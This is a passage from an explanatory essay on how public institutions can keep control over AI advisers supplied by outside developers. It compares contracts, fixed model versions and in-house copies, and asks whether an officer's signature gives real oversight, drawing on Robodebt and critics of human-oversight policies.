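The rulings concern US procurement law and put no duty on a bank, but the majority's point about future versions applies more widely. Any institution that updates its adviser accepts new choices by the developer, whoever the developer is. The obvious response is to test each version before use, and Lin noted that the government had not explained why its own tests would be insufficient. Such tests might still fall short because they can miss rare kinds of case.

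The dispute also shows how quickly an institution can lose its adviser. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to Lin's ruling, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to authorise a Claude model the next day, and the Treasury had none available by the end of the following week. An agency that loses access to a model may still have to defend earlier decisions the model advised on.

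An institution can limit the supplier's power in three main ways:

| | Who can change the model | What is available for a late appeal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contract terms on a hosted model** | The supplier, within the terms | Whatever the supplier agreed to keep | Small customers have little bargaining power |
| **A fixed version on the supplier's servers** | The supplier, when it withdraws the version | The same version, until withdrawal | The supplier may still change the filters around it |
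| **A copy run in-house** | The institution | The exact model, if staff archive it with its settings | The institution needs hardware and skilled staff |

A contract can require the supplier to give notice of changes, provide access to logs and help with investigations. Canada's directive requires departments to secure the right to access and test a supplier's software, including every released version, when needed for an audit or court case. In the licence example, this right would let the regulator rerun the refused application on the model it had used. But if the supplier breaks the contract by deleting a version, the institution's claim against the supplier does not by itself restore that version.

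Using a fixed version of the model prevents unexpected changes between tests. The institution can test a new version before switching to it, provided the supplier gives enough notice before withdrawing the old one.

Running a copy of the model in-house gives the institution the most control and keeps its files private. It does not remove any bias that the developer trained into the model, and many of the strongest models cannot be run this way. Staff can add amended rules to the source documents, but a copy trained before the change may still apply the old ones. For routine checks of dates and documents, being able to reproduce a verdict years later probably outweighs these drawbacks. For harder judgements, a fixed version of a stronger hosted model may be better, as long as the institution keeps its own complete records.

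### Does a signature protect anyone?

Most of these rules rely on a person to check the output. A person can phone the applicant, notice that a rule makes no sense in a particular case, and refuse to sign. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the danger of removing such checks. From 2015 the government estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, and used the estimates to claim back welfare payments. It dropped much of the work that staff had done before raising a debt, and pursued hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. The scheme used simple arithmetic rather than a language model, so it shows the value of checks more than any danger specific to AI. People at a higher level could also have stopped it, because government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method was unlawful.

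Critics reply that a signature often protects the institution more than the applicant. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make faulty tools look acceptable. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares the human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the operator takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails.

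The experiments on staff support both sides, since reviewers caught most wrong advice when they could see the evidence, but not when they had to rely on memory. Whether an officer's signature is a safeguard therefore depends on whether the officer can see the evidence when signing.

In the licence case, the officer had one working day to read 200 applications. If reading each one with its annexes takes 20 minutes, the job takes about 67 hours, so the officer could have caught the error only by luck. The manager who set the workload could have prevented it, and so could whoever approved the search program without checking that it found annexes. If the officer had had 40 minutes, a link to the annex and the authority to grant the licence, it would be fair to hold the officer responsible for not checking the annex.

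Records can make the blame fairer or less fair. If a log shows that an officer spent two minutes on a file, that looks like negligence unless the regulator also records how many files the officer had that day. The officer's power to disagree with the adviser also matters. If managers question every rejection of the adviser's verdict but never an acceptance, formal authority to override it gives the officer little real power to disagree.

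Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it and provide evidence that its form of human oversight works. This is better than only requiring a signature, because it places the burden on the people who design the process. The full procedure would be expensive for a small authority, which could reasonably limit it to refusals and other decisions that are hard to reverse. Making a named senior manager responsible, as the UK's bank guidance does, has a similar advantage, since that person can change the workload or withdraw the tool.

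An institution that cannot give its officers enough time to review each case could admit that its decisions are automated. It would then have to follow the rules for automated decisions, which under the GDPR often include a right to human intervention and to contest the result. An applicant who can ask an officer to spend 40 minutes on the case after a refusal may be better protected than one whose file got a two-minute review before the decision.
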